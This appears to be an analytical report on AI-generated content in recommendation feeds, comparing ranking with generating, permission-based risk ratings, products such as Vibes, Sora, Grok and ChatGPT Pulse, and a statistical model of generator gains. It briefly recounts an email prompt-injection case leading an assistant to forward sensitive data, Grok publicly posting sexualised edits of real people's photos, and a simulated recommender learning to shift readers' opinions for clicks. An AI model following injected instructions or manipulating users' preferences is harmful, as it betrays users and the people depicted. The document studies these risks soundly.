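# Feeds of AI-generated content and the line between ranking and generating

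## Ranking, generating and what permission-based ratings count

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees on a platform, such as the posts in a Facebook feed or the next video on YouTube. Its catalogue is the set of existing items it can choose from. For most of these systems' history, people made nearly everything in the catalogue and the software only decided who saw what. Since 2025, a few companies have run feeds that also supply the tools for making the items, as Meta's Vibes and OpenAI's Sora app did with AI-generated video. Text, images, audio or video that an AI model produced wholly or mainly is called synthetic content.

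Adding a generator to a feed makes the system's risk harder to rate. One common method rates risk by what a system has permission to do, and it isn't obvious that making a video counts as an action under that method.

### How a ranking-only feed works

A ranking-only system can choose and order catalogue items but cannot make or alter them. Platforms keep many details secret, but Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together a common design from company posts, employees' academic papers, journalism and leaked documents. What the companies have published since fits this design well.

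The system starts by gathering candidates. Moderation filters remove items that break the platform's rules, and a fast model that uses little compute then cuts the rest to a shortlist. The model has to be fast and light because the full set can run to billions of items, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025). Google's course material on recommenders puts YouTube's shortlist at hundreds or thousands of videos. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), based on the code X released in 2025, gives about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the viewer follows and some from strangers. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* gives roughly 10 to 100 short videos for Reels.

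A heavier model then predicts how the viewer would respond to each candidate. Measured responses such as clicks, watch time, shares and comments are called engagement. X's default ranking model in the 2025 release estimates 15 probabilities for each post. Meta's predictions for Facebook Reels include how long the viewer will watch, whether she will finish, and whether she will hide the video. These predictions rely mostly on past behaviour. *SOLAR* (2026) describes a ranking model at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that processes 12,000 past actions and 3,000 candidates per request, with a target time of 25 milliseconds.

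Next the system combines the predictions into one score. X (2026), in the documentation for its "For You" feed, gives the formula as a weighted sum:

Score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −50. One post has a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a reply and 0.05% of a report, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.025 = 0.175. A second post has a 5% chance of a like, 3% of a reply and 0.1% of a report, so it scores 0.05 + 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.30. The second post ranks higher, although it is half as likely to get a like and twice as likely to get a report. If the reply weight were 1 instead of 10, the first post would rank higher, with a score of 0.085 to the second's 0.03.

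Much of the power over a feed therefore lies in a few numbers that the operator picks and outsiders rarely see. Bekavac and Mayer report that a file accompanying X's 2023 release gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. In the 2025 release, all 30 weights default to zero, and the company sets the real values in a configuration it does not publish.

The system sorts items by score and then adjusts the order. Thorburn and colleagues mention that Instagram penalizes successive posts from the same author. X's code, at its default settings, multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply, so a post that meets both conditions keeps about 56% of its score. The viewer then sees the top items, usually with advertisements between them.

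Finally, the system logs what the viewer did and uses the log to train the prediction models. Some platforms do this more or less continuously. According to *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026), Kuaishou's advertising system includes online learning, meaning the model keeps updating as new responses arrive.

That last step closes a loop. Each round changes the predictions and therefore the order of the videos, but not the videos themselves.

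### What a permission-based rating counts

An actuator, such as a payment, a file write or a motor, is a means by which a system directly changes something outside itself. The idea is old in AI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) collect seven definitions of an AI agent in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The earliest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, requires sensors to perceive with and "effectors" to act with. A permission is an operator's authorisation for a system to use a given actuator, tool or body of data. A permission-based rating is a risk score that depends mainly on which permissions a system holds.

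There is a sound reason to rate systems by their permissions, which limit what a manipulated model can do. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the software security group OWASP, gives the example of a personal assistant that summarises incoming email. The assistant only needs to read email, but the developer has installed an add-on that can also send it. An attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions, and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. With read-only access, the model might still follow the hidden instructions, but it couldn't send anything. OWASP attributes such failures to too many functions, too many permissions and too much freedom to act without a person's approval. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also lists sending external emails as a high-impact action, along with deleting records and making purchases.

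Counting permissions is good engineering for agents. Permissions are easy to check before anything goes wrong, and removing one strictly limits the damage, however badly the model behaves. The same count causes problems when applied to a system that works by showing things to people.

Suppose a toy scale gives one point for each of five permissions: reading private data, changing or deleting files, sending messages to outsiders, spending money, and moving machinery. An email assistant that reads one accountant's mailbox, deletes junk and sends replies scores three. A ranker gives an app an ordered list of videos to show two billion people. It reads their viewing histories but has none of the other four permissions, so it scores one. It would still score one with another billion viewers. The assistant would also score one if it lost permission to delete and send email.

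The toy scale leaves out reach, the number of people who see a system's output and how often they see it. Reach can be very large while permissions stay the same. SOLAR went into a production app with more than 400 million daily users after a test in which it raised video views by 0.68%. According to the same paper, a gain of 0.12% already counts as meaningful in this business. Kuaishou slightly changed what a very large number of people watched, and nothing in the account of that change involves a new permission. Some legal rules do depend on size. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, places its heaviest duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

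The toy scale could be called rigged, since it has no line for "puts items on strangers' screens". Adding that line would give the ranker one point, but a system that puts items on three screens would get the same point, so the fix does little unless the scale also counts people. One reason to leave the line out is that a video on a screen changes nothing further until someone watches it and does something as a result, whereas a payment goes through whether or not anyone is persuaded. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call settings of the first kind "mediated", because a system affects the world there only through human interpretation, decisions or actions. They still give mediated influence some weight, and they name scale of impact as a dimension that could improve their scheme. A rating that looks mainly at permissions can therefore be extended to cover rankers. Without that extension, it can miss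 how many people a ranker reaches, as the toy scale does.

### Who sees an item and who makes it

In a ranking-only feed, software controls who sees the content that people choose to make. The ranker can show a fake video of a bank run to almost nobody or to ten million people, but someone has to make the video first.

In practice the line is less clean than that, because rankers affect what people choose to make. Bekavac and Mayer note that after X's releases, bloggers searched the code for ways to get posts in front of more people. Instagram's system estimates, among other things, how likely a viewer is to use a reel's audio in one of their own, according to Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*. A ranker can therefore lead people to make new content by rewarding it. But a person still has to decide to make each item and then do the work, whereas a generator can take over the work,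 the decision, or both.

A ranker can use a large AI model without becoming a generator. X's 2025 code can attach labels from Grok, the company's language model, to every post in the ranking pipeline, and filters can then remove posts labeled as spam, gore, violence or adult content. In that role, Grok affects what viewers see but doesn't write any of the posts.

### Four arrangements

In a generating feed, the operator supplies both the ranking and the model that makes some or all of the items. The term covers several quite different products. The four arrangements described here range from no generation to generation for a single viewer. The invented examples follow Nadia, a viewer who likes videos about baking bread.

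1. Ranking only. A baker in Lyon films a loaf and uploads the video. The app shows it to Nadia because she has finished similar ones.
2. Users prompt the platform's generator and the feed ranks the results. Another user types "a loaf that rises into a castle" into the app, the platform's model makes the clip, and the ranker places it in Nadia's feed and forty thousand others.
3. The platform generates items unasked. Baking does well on Sundays, so on Saturday night the platform's software produces five hundred bread clips without a prompt from any user. They enter the catalogue and compete with the baker's.
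4. The platform generates items for one viewer and trains the generator on viewers' responses. The app makes a clip for Nadia alone, set in the kind of kitchen she tends to linger over. She watches it twice. Her response updates the generator as well as the ranker, and the next clip has more of whatever held her.

A feed can contain synthetic content and still belong to arrangement 1. If the castle's author had made the same clip with another company's tool and uploaded it, the feed would still be ranking-only, and Nadia would have seen the same thing. Arrangements 1 and 2 differ in who supplies the generator. In arrangement 3, no user asks for the item. In arrangement 4, the loop that previously adjusted only the order of the videos also adjusts their content.

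Researchers sketched most of this before any of the current products existed. *Generative Recommendation* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) proposed placing an AI generator beside the ordinary ranker. The generator would use a viewer's instructions and clicks to edit an existing item or create a new one. The result could join the catalogue and be ranked with the other items, or it could go straight to the viewer without being ranked, for example if she had repeatedly rejected human-made items. This second route is close to arrangement 4. The paper also identified a problem specific to it: an item generated from one person's data may reveal something about her if it later reaches other people.

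Their title has since become confusing, because "generative recommender" now usually means a recommender that is built like a language model and generates the identifier of an item. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes one at Kuaishou. The system first gives every video a "semantic ID", a sequence of three codes that runs from coarse to fine, so that similar videos tend to share their first codes. It then reads a viewer's history, generates codes one after another, much as a chatbot generates words, and looks up the video that the finished sequence belongs to. Each code narrows down which existing video the sequence could refer to, and the system does not create new videos.

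OneRec handled about a quarter of requests in the main parts of Kuaishou's two apps, and the company used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to tune it to viewers' preferences. It still belongs to arrangement 1. Even the typical failures of these models are those of a ranker. Li (2026), in *Understanding Semantic IDs*, tested TIGER, a well-known model of this type, on items that people went on to choose. Of those that were still plausible recommendations before the ID codes began to narrow the field, only 29.9% survived to the last code. The model was losing track of good items that existed rather than inventing bad ones.

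The practical test is whether the system returns a pointer to an existing item or a new item. Whether moving from ranking to generating should change a system's score under a permission-based rating depends first on whether generation adds a permission. Arguably it doesn't, because the generator only writes a file to the operator's own storage and the app already displayed videos. However, OWASP recommends that an AI application that creates and posts social media content for a user get that user's approval before posting, which treats posting as a separate action. In arrangement 3, there is no such user to ask. Does generation also add influence over viewers beyond what a ranker already gets from choosing the order? If it adds either a permission or influence, does the rating count it?

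## The feeds launched since 2025 and what became of them

Most of the generating feeds launched since 2025 fit arrangement 2, in which users prompt the generator and the feed ranks the results. The two exceptions are Grok, the language model on X, which posted images from its own account, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Pulse, which prepares items for one reader before she asks for them. None of the products in the table is known to do everything in arrangement 4, though Pulse and Meta's advertising tools each do part of it.

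| Product | Who starts a generation | Who publishes the item | Closest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibes (Meta) | A user | The user | 2 |
| Sora (OpenAI, closed April 2026) | A user | The user | 2 |
| Pocket (Meta) | A user | The user | 2 |
| Grok's image replies (X) | A user who tags Grok | Grok's account | 2 |
| ChatGPT Pulse (OpenAI) | OpenAI's software | Nobody, since the item goes to one reader | Between 3 and 4 |
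| AI ad tools (Meta) | An advertiser | The advertiser | 2, with part of the loop in 4 |

### Vibes

Meta launched Vibes on 25 September 2025 as a feed of short AI-generated videos inside the app for its assistant, Meta AI. According to Meta's help page, users can make a video by animating a generated image, uploading their own image or editing an existing video. They can post only AI-generated videos, so they have to animate a still image before posting it. To post, they pick a video from their saved media and tap a button to send it to the feed, where it is public and anyone else on the app can remix it.

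A person decides to generate each item in Vibes and then decides to publish it, so the generator itself does not need to be given permission to post.

According to El Balad's *ميتا تطلق تطبيقا جديدا لفيديوهات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian news report from February 2026, Vibes users can also send a finished clip by private message or post it to Stories and Reels on Instagram and Facebook. There it appears alongside filmed videos, and its viewers may never have opened Vibes. Instagram alone has 2 billion daily users, so the audience of the Vibes app is a poor measure of the generator's reach. A better measure would require knowing the share of AI-generated items in ordinary feeds, which outside audits have tried to estimate.

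Meta has published little about how many people use Vibes. In October 2025 its managers told investors that usage was growing every week and that media creation in the app had risen more than tenfold since the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*. Without a starting figure, the increase doesn't show how much media people create in the app. The managers also mentioned 20 billion images, but that total covers all of Meta's generation tools.

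In February 2026 Meta began testing a standalone Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico. Pulse Nigeria's *Meta Gives Its AI‑Generated Video Feature “Vibes” an App of Its Own* reprinted a company statement citing "strong early traction", but El Balad noted that Meta gave no specific numbers. Meta also planned to cap free generations each month and sell subscriptions for more. By June 2026 its help page described both a Vibes app and a Vibes website, though neither service was available everywhere. Posts appeared in both the Vibes and Meta AI feeds.

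It is harder to establish whether viewers' responses train the generator. Meta states that it uses people's "interactions with AIs" to improve its AI. Prompts and remix requests clearly count as interactions, but the help page leaves open whether watching a stranger's clip to the end does. If viewing doesn't count, Meta trains the generator on what people ask for but not on what they watch, and Vibes belongs in arrangement 2. If viewing does count, Vibes has part of the loop in arrangement 4, although a person still starts each generation.

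Data also passes between the recommender and the assistant in both directions. Meta uses the interests it infers from the content and ads people view to personalise their interactions with its AI. In some regions, it also uses those interactions to personalise content and ads. Meta doesn't specify whether the personalisation extends to generated video. If it does, a viewer's history could influence a video even when she wrote the prompt herself. For example, if Nadia, the viewer who likes baking videos, asks for "a cosy kitchen at dawn", the model might add a loaf on the table because of what she has watched before.

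### Sora

OpenAI launched its Sora app on 30 September 2025, five days after Vibes. Users generated short videos from prompts, posted them and remixed each other's. A feature called Cameo let them put a consenting person's likeness into a clip.

OpenAI disclosed more about its ranker than Meta did. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists five groups of signals that the company might use:

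- what the viewer had done on Sora, such as posts, likes, comments, follows and remixes, along with her general location;
- her ChatGPT history, unless she turned this off;
- how other people had responded to a post, including views, likes and remixes;
- the author's follower count and the performance of earlier posts;
- whether the post was safe or broke the rules.

ChatGPT history is unusual because people tell a chatbot about illnesses, debts and quarrels that they might never reveal by scrolling. A rating that counts access to private data should be higher for a feed that uses this history, but a coarse rating may not be. On the toy scale, an ordinary ranker already has the point for private data, so adding chat histories would not raise its score.

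OpenAI wanted the Sora feed to favour creativity and active participation over passive scrolling. Its ranker predicted whether a viewer would like a post and whether she would "riff off" it. Instagram similarly predicts whether a viewer will reuse a reel's audio, but that viewer still has to film something. On Sora she only had to type a sentence and OpenAI's model generated the video, so each correct prediction of a riff could quickly lead to another item in the catalogue. The ranker could therefore increase the generator's output even though neither system was permitted to start a generation itself.

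Because OpenAI's model generated every post in the app, the company could also refuse a prompt before any video existed, a safeguard unavailable to a platform that only ranks uploads. OpenAI also used automated scans of the feed, human reviewers, user reports and stricter filters for teenagers. It could keep a video out of the feed for reasons such as engagement bait or the use of a living person's likeness without consent. Platforms that accept uploads can take these other measures too.

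This is a reasonable argument for giving some generating feeds a lower risk score than an upload feed with the same audience. How much lower depends on how often the refusals work. OpenAI acknowledged that some generations would get past its guardrails, but the feed policy has no figure for how many did. The policy also doesn't cover whether viewers' responses trained the video model. Based on what OpenAI disclosed, Sora fits arrangement 2.

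Downloads of the Sora app fell, and OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. The product ended on 26 April, just under seven months after its launch. Published estimates of its running cost are unconfirmed and differ by more than tenfold, so it is unclear from them how much cost contributed to the closure.

Even without a reliable total, it is clear that generating videos costs a platform more than ranking them. A ranking-only platform gets most of its videos from people who bear the cost of making them, whereas a generating feed pays for computing every time someone tries a prompt, including for the many clips that nobody else will watch. If a clip costs one dollar to generate, the cost per view is a four-hundredth of a cent when forty thousand people see it, but a dollar when the platform makes it for Nadia alone, as in arrangement 4. Cheaper models would narrow that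 gap in dollars, but a clip made for one person would still cost forty thousand times as much per view. This may be one reason the video feeds have so far stayed in arrangement 2.

### When the generated item is a program

Meta extended the same format from videos to software in July 2026. Its Pocket app lets people describe a small game or interactive experience, which the company calls a "gizmo", and have AI write the code. A social feed shows what others have built (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta's new app is basically social media for vibe-coded games and experiences*). The app reached the United States in August (Bonk, 2026, *Meta's app for creating generative AI minigames is now available*).

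A user starts each generation and shares the result, so Pocket belongs in arrangement 2 with Vibes and Sora. Their videos only play, but a Pocket gizmo can respond to touch and, as Gangwar notes, can use the phone's camera and stored photos. This matters for a permission-based rating because the generated item itself can access private data. The risk depends on what the code can do with the pictures, especially whether it can send them anywhere. Phones normally ask the owner before an app can use the camera, which gives her some control, but she might not expect the permission she gave Pocket to cover a game that a stranger has just generated.

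Whether generation adds a permission thus depends on the kind of item. A generated program may give the feed new access to the viewer's phone, but a generated video does not.

### Grok's image replies

Vibes and Sora let users view a clip before deciding whether to publish it, but Grok's image feature on X did not. When a user tagged Grok beneath someone else's photograph and asked for an altered version, Grok's account posted the result as a public reply. This became a scandal in January 2026, because users were requesting sexualised versions of photographs of real people and Grok was posting them. X then restricted the feature.

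A user started each generation, so the case belongs in arrangement 2. X's ordinary ranker could then distribute the reply like any other post. The case differs in who published the image, because the user who requested it didn't have to approve it before it was posted. The person in the photograph had no say either. OWASP advises that an application get its user's approval before posting, which would have added a human check and made the users the publishers. That check alone would probably not have prevented the harm, since many of the users wanted the image they had asked for.

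A permission-based rating would cover Grok's ability to post, since a public reply to a stranger plausibly counts as sending a message to an outsider on the toy scale. But Grok's account already had that permission, because it had been answering users' questions in text for months. When X let the account reply with edited photographs as well, it could do much more damage with the same permission, so its rating would not have changed. To reflect the difference, the rating would also have to include what the system could put in a reply.

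The European Commission opened a formal proceeding against X on 26 January 2026 under the EU's Digital Services Act. It would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, including the spread of manipulated sexual images. On the same day, the Commission widened an existing investigation of X's recommender to cover the move to a ranking system based on Grok. These steps show that the Commission saw enough risk in both the generator and the ranker to investigate them, but they are not a finding that X broke the law.

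### Meta's plan for a third kind of content

Meta has publicly suggested that its feeds will go beyond arrangement 2, without specifying how far. In September 2024 the company announced a test in which Meta AI would create images based on a person's interests or current trends and place them in her Facebook and Instagram feeds without her asking. That is arrangement 3, and an image made for one person would come close to arrangement 4. The following month Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that he expected the company's feeds to include a new category of content that AI would generate, summarise or assemble from existing material.

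He returned to the idea a year later in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). He said that social media had gone through two eras, the first with posts from friends and family and the second with creators' posts as well, and that AI would add another large body of content. By July 2026 he was speaking of a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content". According to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), this content would come from the company's new image and video models, Muse Image and Muse Video, and would appear alongside posts from friends and creators.

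"Personalized" could mean two things. Users might make an enormous number of videos with Meta's models, and the ranker would pick the ones that suit each viewer, which would be arrangement 2 on a larger scale. Or Meta's software might make videos for each viewer, as in arrangement 4. Zuckerberg didn't say whether users or the software would start the generations. He may have meant the software, since an infinite catalogue is easier to imagine if no one has to type the prompts.

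The results Meta reported on that July 2026 call came mostly from ranking. Time spent on Instagram had grown by a double-digit percentage over the year, which Susan Li, the finance chief, attributed largely to better recommendations in Feed and Reels. Time spent on video on Facebook rose 9% worldwide and over 10% in the United States and Canada, and she credited ranking for the North American increase too. The remarks included no comparable figure for AI-generated posts, and the gains from generated videos were still a forecast.

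When Meta released the new models on 7 July, it advertised in *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* that Muse Image "draws on Instagram for social context". The company withdrew a Muse Image feature from Instagram after three days, but still planned to roll out the model more widely to advertisers at the end of the month. The withdrawal shows that a statement to investors about what feeds will contain is weak evidence of what users will accept.

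By the October 2026 earnings call, Meta was emphasizing a personal agent, also called Muse. In Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation of the call, Zuckerberg says that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the agent within a month and a half. Shopping was its most common use, with an average order above $200, and people also connected it to their email and calendars. His translated remarks don't repeat the July prediction about generated content or mention Vibes. Because the translation is abridged and executives usually talk about their newest product, the omission is only slight evidence that the plan has changed.

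The feed improvements on that call were again in ranking. Facebook had introduced what it calls generative retrieval, which, like Kuaishou's OneRec, selects existing posts. According to Eastmoney, the method now covers about a quarter of Facebook feed content from outside a person's friends and half of Reels traffic, and it raised Reels watch time by 1%.

The agent and the feeds may not stay separate. Zuckerberg said that users could connect Muse to Meta's other services to better personalise their content and ads. If information from a user's inbox reached the feed that way, the ranker would have much more sensitive data but no new power to act.

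### ChatGPT Pulse

ChatGPT Pulse, a product outside social media, is the clearest case of a company generating items without being asked. OpenAI released it on 25 September 2025, the same day as Vibes, at first for subscribers to its most expensive individual plan. Overnight, ChatGPT looks for information that might interest the user, drawing on past conversations and feedback about earlier editions. In the morning it presents a short set of illustrated cards. If the user connects her email and calendar, Pulse might also draft a meeting agenda or suggest a restaurant for a trip.

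If Nadia tells ChatGPT on Monday that her sourdough keeps collapsing, she might find a card on Tuesday morning about proofing times in cold kitchens. She didn't request the card, and no one else will see it. If she marks it as useful, she might get another on Wednesday about flour.

Pulse goes further than arrangement 3 because it makes its items for a single reader. Whether it reaches arrangement 4 depends on how it uses that reader's feedback. OpenAI said feedback would shape later editions, and a system can do that in at least two ways. It can store a note that Nadia likes baking tips and read the note the next time it writes, leaving the model unchanged, or it can use her response as training data and adjust the model. Only adjusting the model meets the definition of arrangement 4, and OpenAI's description doesn't establish that Pulse does this.

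Nadia may find it hard to tell a stored note from training, since the next card changes in either case. But a stored note affects only her cards, while training on the responses of millions of people could teach the model what holds readers' attention in general, and it would use that skill in every item it wrote for anyone.

Pulse also differs from a social feed in ways that limit the risk. It offers a fixed daily set of cards instead of an endless scroll, and it began with a small group of paying users. Its additional permissions are easy to see and optional. If a user connects her inbox, a permission-based rating would count the system's access to that private data, but it has no obvious way to count the system's choice of what to write about.

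### Advertising

Meta's advertising business has gone further than its video feeds in using viewers' responses to decide what to make next. Its Advantage+ tools automate campaign work that advertisers used to do by hand, such as choosing the audience and dividing the budget, and related tools generate the images and text. An advertiser starts the process and pays for the result, so she is the equivalent of the user in arrangement 2.

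Revenue through Meta's end-to-end automated ad tools was running at $60 billion a year in October 2025, according to PYMNTS, and at over $75 billion by July 2026, according to Meta. The later figure is a little under a third of Meta's annual advertising revenue, based on the $59.4 billion it earned in the second quarter of 2026. Both figures include automated campaigns whether or not AI made the images, so they don't measure revenue from AI-generated ads. Li's main example was Underneat, an Indian clothing company that got 13% more purchases after it automated its audience, placements and budget. She didn't credit any of that increase to generated images.

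There is less evidence on generation itself. More than 9 million small businesses use at least one of Meta's AI tools for making ads, and use of image generation more than doubled in the second quarter. Neither figure measures how many of the ads people see are AI-generated. A business that used AI once to extend a background counts the same as one that generates every ad it runs.

In the same quarter, Meta introduced a tool that is more important for the four arrangements. Li described it as a way to turn "real performance signals" into an advertiser's next creative decision. An advertiser runs several ads, and Meta measures how people respond. The tool helps the advertiser's team work out which ads did well, and the team then generates and runs new versions along the same lines. Responses therefore influence the content of the next ad, as in arrangement 4, but the loop learns from an audience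 instead of one viewer, and people at the advertiser or its agency remain involved between the measurement and the next ad. Meta has also used performance data directly to train a model that writes ad text, in a trial that belongs with the experiments on changing content.

On the same call, Li presented the "Meta Generative Recommender", which uses language models to predict the best ad for each person instead of scoring every possible ad separately. Like OneRec, it selects only from existing items, though these can include AI-generated ads.

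If arrangement 4 arrives at scale, advertising is a likely place for it to appear first. A video feed has to recover the cost of a personal clip from a few seconds of someone's attention, while an advertiser can weigh that cost against the profit from a sale. If making an ad for one shopper costs $1 and raises her chance of buying a jacket with a $40 profit margin by five percentage points, the ad adds $2 of expected margin, so the advertiser has a reason to make another for the next shopper.

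## Theory: what a generator adds to a ranker

The jacket example assumed that an ad made for one shopper would beat the ads the advertiser already had. If one of those ads suited her just as well, the generator would cost a dollar and add nothing. The same goes for a feed of videos, where the value a generator adds is the difference between the best item it could make for a viewer and the best item the ranker could already find.

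### Choosing from a larger set

Let C be the catalogue, and let f(x) be the appeal of item x to one viewer, meaning the engagement the operator can expect from her. A ranker looks for the item in C with the highest f(x). A generator widens the search to a larger set X, which contains everything in C plus every item the model could make. Since every item in C is also in X,

max f(x) over X ≥ max f(x) over C.

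Adding generated items to a catalogue can't make the best available item less appealing. This is true even if the generator is terrible, because the operator can still show the best catalogue item. But the gain could be large or zero, and a real system might not find the best item, whether or not the set includes generated ones. A more appealing item also isn't necessarily better for the viewer.

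People who propose generators tend to think the gap is large. Wang and colleagues give the example of a music video by a certain singer in a certain style, which might be impossible or too expensive for people to make. Patron, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations Beyond Catalogs*, point out that ordinary recommenders are built on the assumption that an engaging item exists for every viewer at every moment. *NextAds* (2026) makes a similar complaint about video advertising, where a system usually picks from a small set of finished ads. It proposes adjusting the video when it is shown and refining it as viewers respond. According to *Recommendation as Generation* (2026), even OneRec-type recommenders keep selecting content separate from generating it, so an operator can't optimise the two together.

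### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose each item's appeal to Nadia is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An item at 0 is average for her, and about one item in 44 is above 2.

A ranker that could see true appeal would show her the best of n items. For large n, the expected appeal of that item is roughly

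√(2 ln n) − (ln ln n + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln n)) + 0.577 / √(2 ln n).

The first two terms are a standard centring constant, which Ma and Tian (2025) use to study how the largest of n normal draws behaves as n grows. The last term corrects for the skew of that largest draw. For a million items the sum is 5.26 − 0.49 + 0.11, or about 4.9 standard deviations. For a billion items it is about 6.1, and for a trillion about 7.1. Making the catalogue a thousand times larger therefore adds about one standard deviation, slightly less each time.

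If the million items instead come from a generator whose average item is one standard deviation more appealing to Nadia, the whole bell curve moves one unit to the right, and the expected maximum rises from 4.9 to 5.9. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web essay on this kind of problem, uses the same rule that a change in the mean adds directly to the expected maximum. In this example, a modest improvement in the average item raises the maximum about as much as a thousandfold increase in the number of items.

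Real rankers predict appeal imperfectly. Suppose their predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with true appeal. An item's expected true appeal is then half its predicted appeal, with both measured in standard deviations. The top item of a million has a predicted appeal of about 4.9, but on average Nadia likes it only 2.4 standard deviations more than an average item. The figure is 3.0 for a billion items and 3.6 for a trillion, so each thousandfold increase now adds only about half a standard deviation.

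The ranker will also almost never put her true favourite first. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* notes that even when two measures have a correlation of 0.95, it is nearly impossible for the same item out of a million to come top on both.

Raising the average quality of items helps just as much when the ranker predicts poorly. If generated items are one standard deviation better on average, the item the ranker picks is also one standard deviation better on average. To get the same improvement from ordinary items, the catalogue would have to be more than a hundred thousand times larger.

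A good enough generator can also match a large pool with very few items. The table gives the number it would have to make for the ranker's pick from them to appeal to Nadia as much as the pick from a million ordinary items.

| Average appeal of generated items | Items needed with perfect predictions | Items needed with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as the catalogue) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
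| 1 standard deviation higher | about 10,000 | about 300 |
| 2 standard deviations higher | about 300 | about 3 |
| 3 standard deviations higher | about 20 | 1 |

At a hypothetical price of a dollar a clip, it would cost about $300 for a generator with an advantage of one standard deviation to match something the feed could already show Nadia for almost nothing. With an advantage of two standard deviations, it would cost about $3. Arrangement 4, where the platform makes clips for one viewer, therefore makes little sense until the generator is very good or very cheap.

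### Ordinary synthetic items and trained generators

A flood of ordinary synthetic items makes the catalogue larger without making its average item better. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) describes such items well in its economic model of creators on a platform. A creator in the model gets a new item without effort by drawing at random from the generator's output, and the result is impersonal because she has little control over it. The worked example suggests that Mark Zuckerberg's "nearly infinite universe" of content would improve Nadia's feed only slightly if it consisted of such items.

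A generator trained on viewers' responses could raise the average itself. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) distinguishes between open-ended generation from a prompt, which most image tools offer, and generation conditioned on a person's preferences. Only the second is tailored to the viewer, so the risk from a generating feed may depend less on how many items it makes than on whether viewers' responses shape them. Several experiments have measured how much generators gain from training on responses.

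This conclusion rests on assumptions that could easily fail, such as independence. *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (2025) models a generator as nearly free to run but dependent on human work for its productivity. If a generator mostly makes near-copies of what people have already made, a billion clips may contain only a few million different ones and so add even less than the example suggests.

The example also assumes that generated items vary as much as the catalogue, although training for appeal may reduce variety. Patron and colleagues' system, REBECA, has a setting that makes images fit a person's tastes more closely but makes them less diverse. Suppose a generator's average is one standard deviation higher than the catalogue's but its spread is half as wide. The best of a million generated items then scores 1 + 0.5 × 4.9, or about 3.4, well below the catalogue's 4.9. With a correlation of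 0.5, the generated pick is still slightly worse, at 2.2 compared with 2.4 for the catalogue.

The result depends most on how appeal is distributed. Under an exponential distribution, where extremely appealing items are much more common, making the catalogue a thousand times larger adds 6.9 standard deviations, which easily beats a generator with an advantage of one. Appeal could also have a ceiling. If the most Nadia can do is watch a clip to the end, and the catalogue already has thousands of clips she would finish, neither a larger catalogue nor a trained generator would add much.

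Finally, the generator has to improve true appeal, not just predicted appeal. If an operator trains it to score well on a ranker whose predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with true appeal, raising predicted appeal by one standard deviation may raise true appeal by only half a standard deviation. The gain could be smaller still if the generator produces items that the ranker overrates.

REBECA illustrates the difficulty. Patron and colleagues trained it on about 193,000 ratings that 210 people gave to photographs. Given only a person's ID and a request for something she would like, it produces a numerical description of an image, which an existing image model turns into a picture without a written prompt. The researchers couldn't show the new pictures to the original raters, so they trained another model to predict whether each person would have liked them. The result is evidence that a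 generator can tailor images to a person's predicted taste, but not that she would actually like them.

### Ranking alone can change preferences

So far Nadia's tastes have stayed fixed. If a feed can change them, the operator can also raise engagement by making her easier to please. This is a serious concern about feeds that generate content, but most formal work on it is about systems that only rank.

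Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give a causal definition of user tampering. A recommendation affects what a viewer clicks now. It can also affect her opinions, which the system can't observe, and her opinions affect what she clicks later. If the operator rewards the system for clicks over a long period, changing her opinions can earn it more reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" when this incentive exists. A system "exploits" tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned from the same training if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

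They tested the idea on five simulated news readers. The recommender made 30 recommendations to each reader, choosing from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. One left-wing reader began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. The simulation included one psychological effect, loosely based on studies of social media, in which seeing posts from the opposing side made a reader more likely to click posts from her own side, up to a 75% chance.

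Tampering could increase clicks here. Thirty left-wing posts with a 40% click rate bring 12 clicks on average. Suppose the feed first shows ten right-wing posts, which bring one click but raise the reader's click rate on left-wing posts to the 75% limit. The remaining twenty posts, all left-wing, then bring 15 clicks on average, for a total of 16.

The trained recommender behaved much this way. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing the reader's tastes, the second quarter mostly showing her the opposing side, and the second half showing her own side. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. With the centrist, whom the simulated effect didn't influence, it stuck to what he already liked. It used the same strategy on readers who weren't in its training set.

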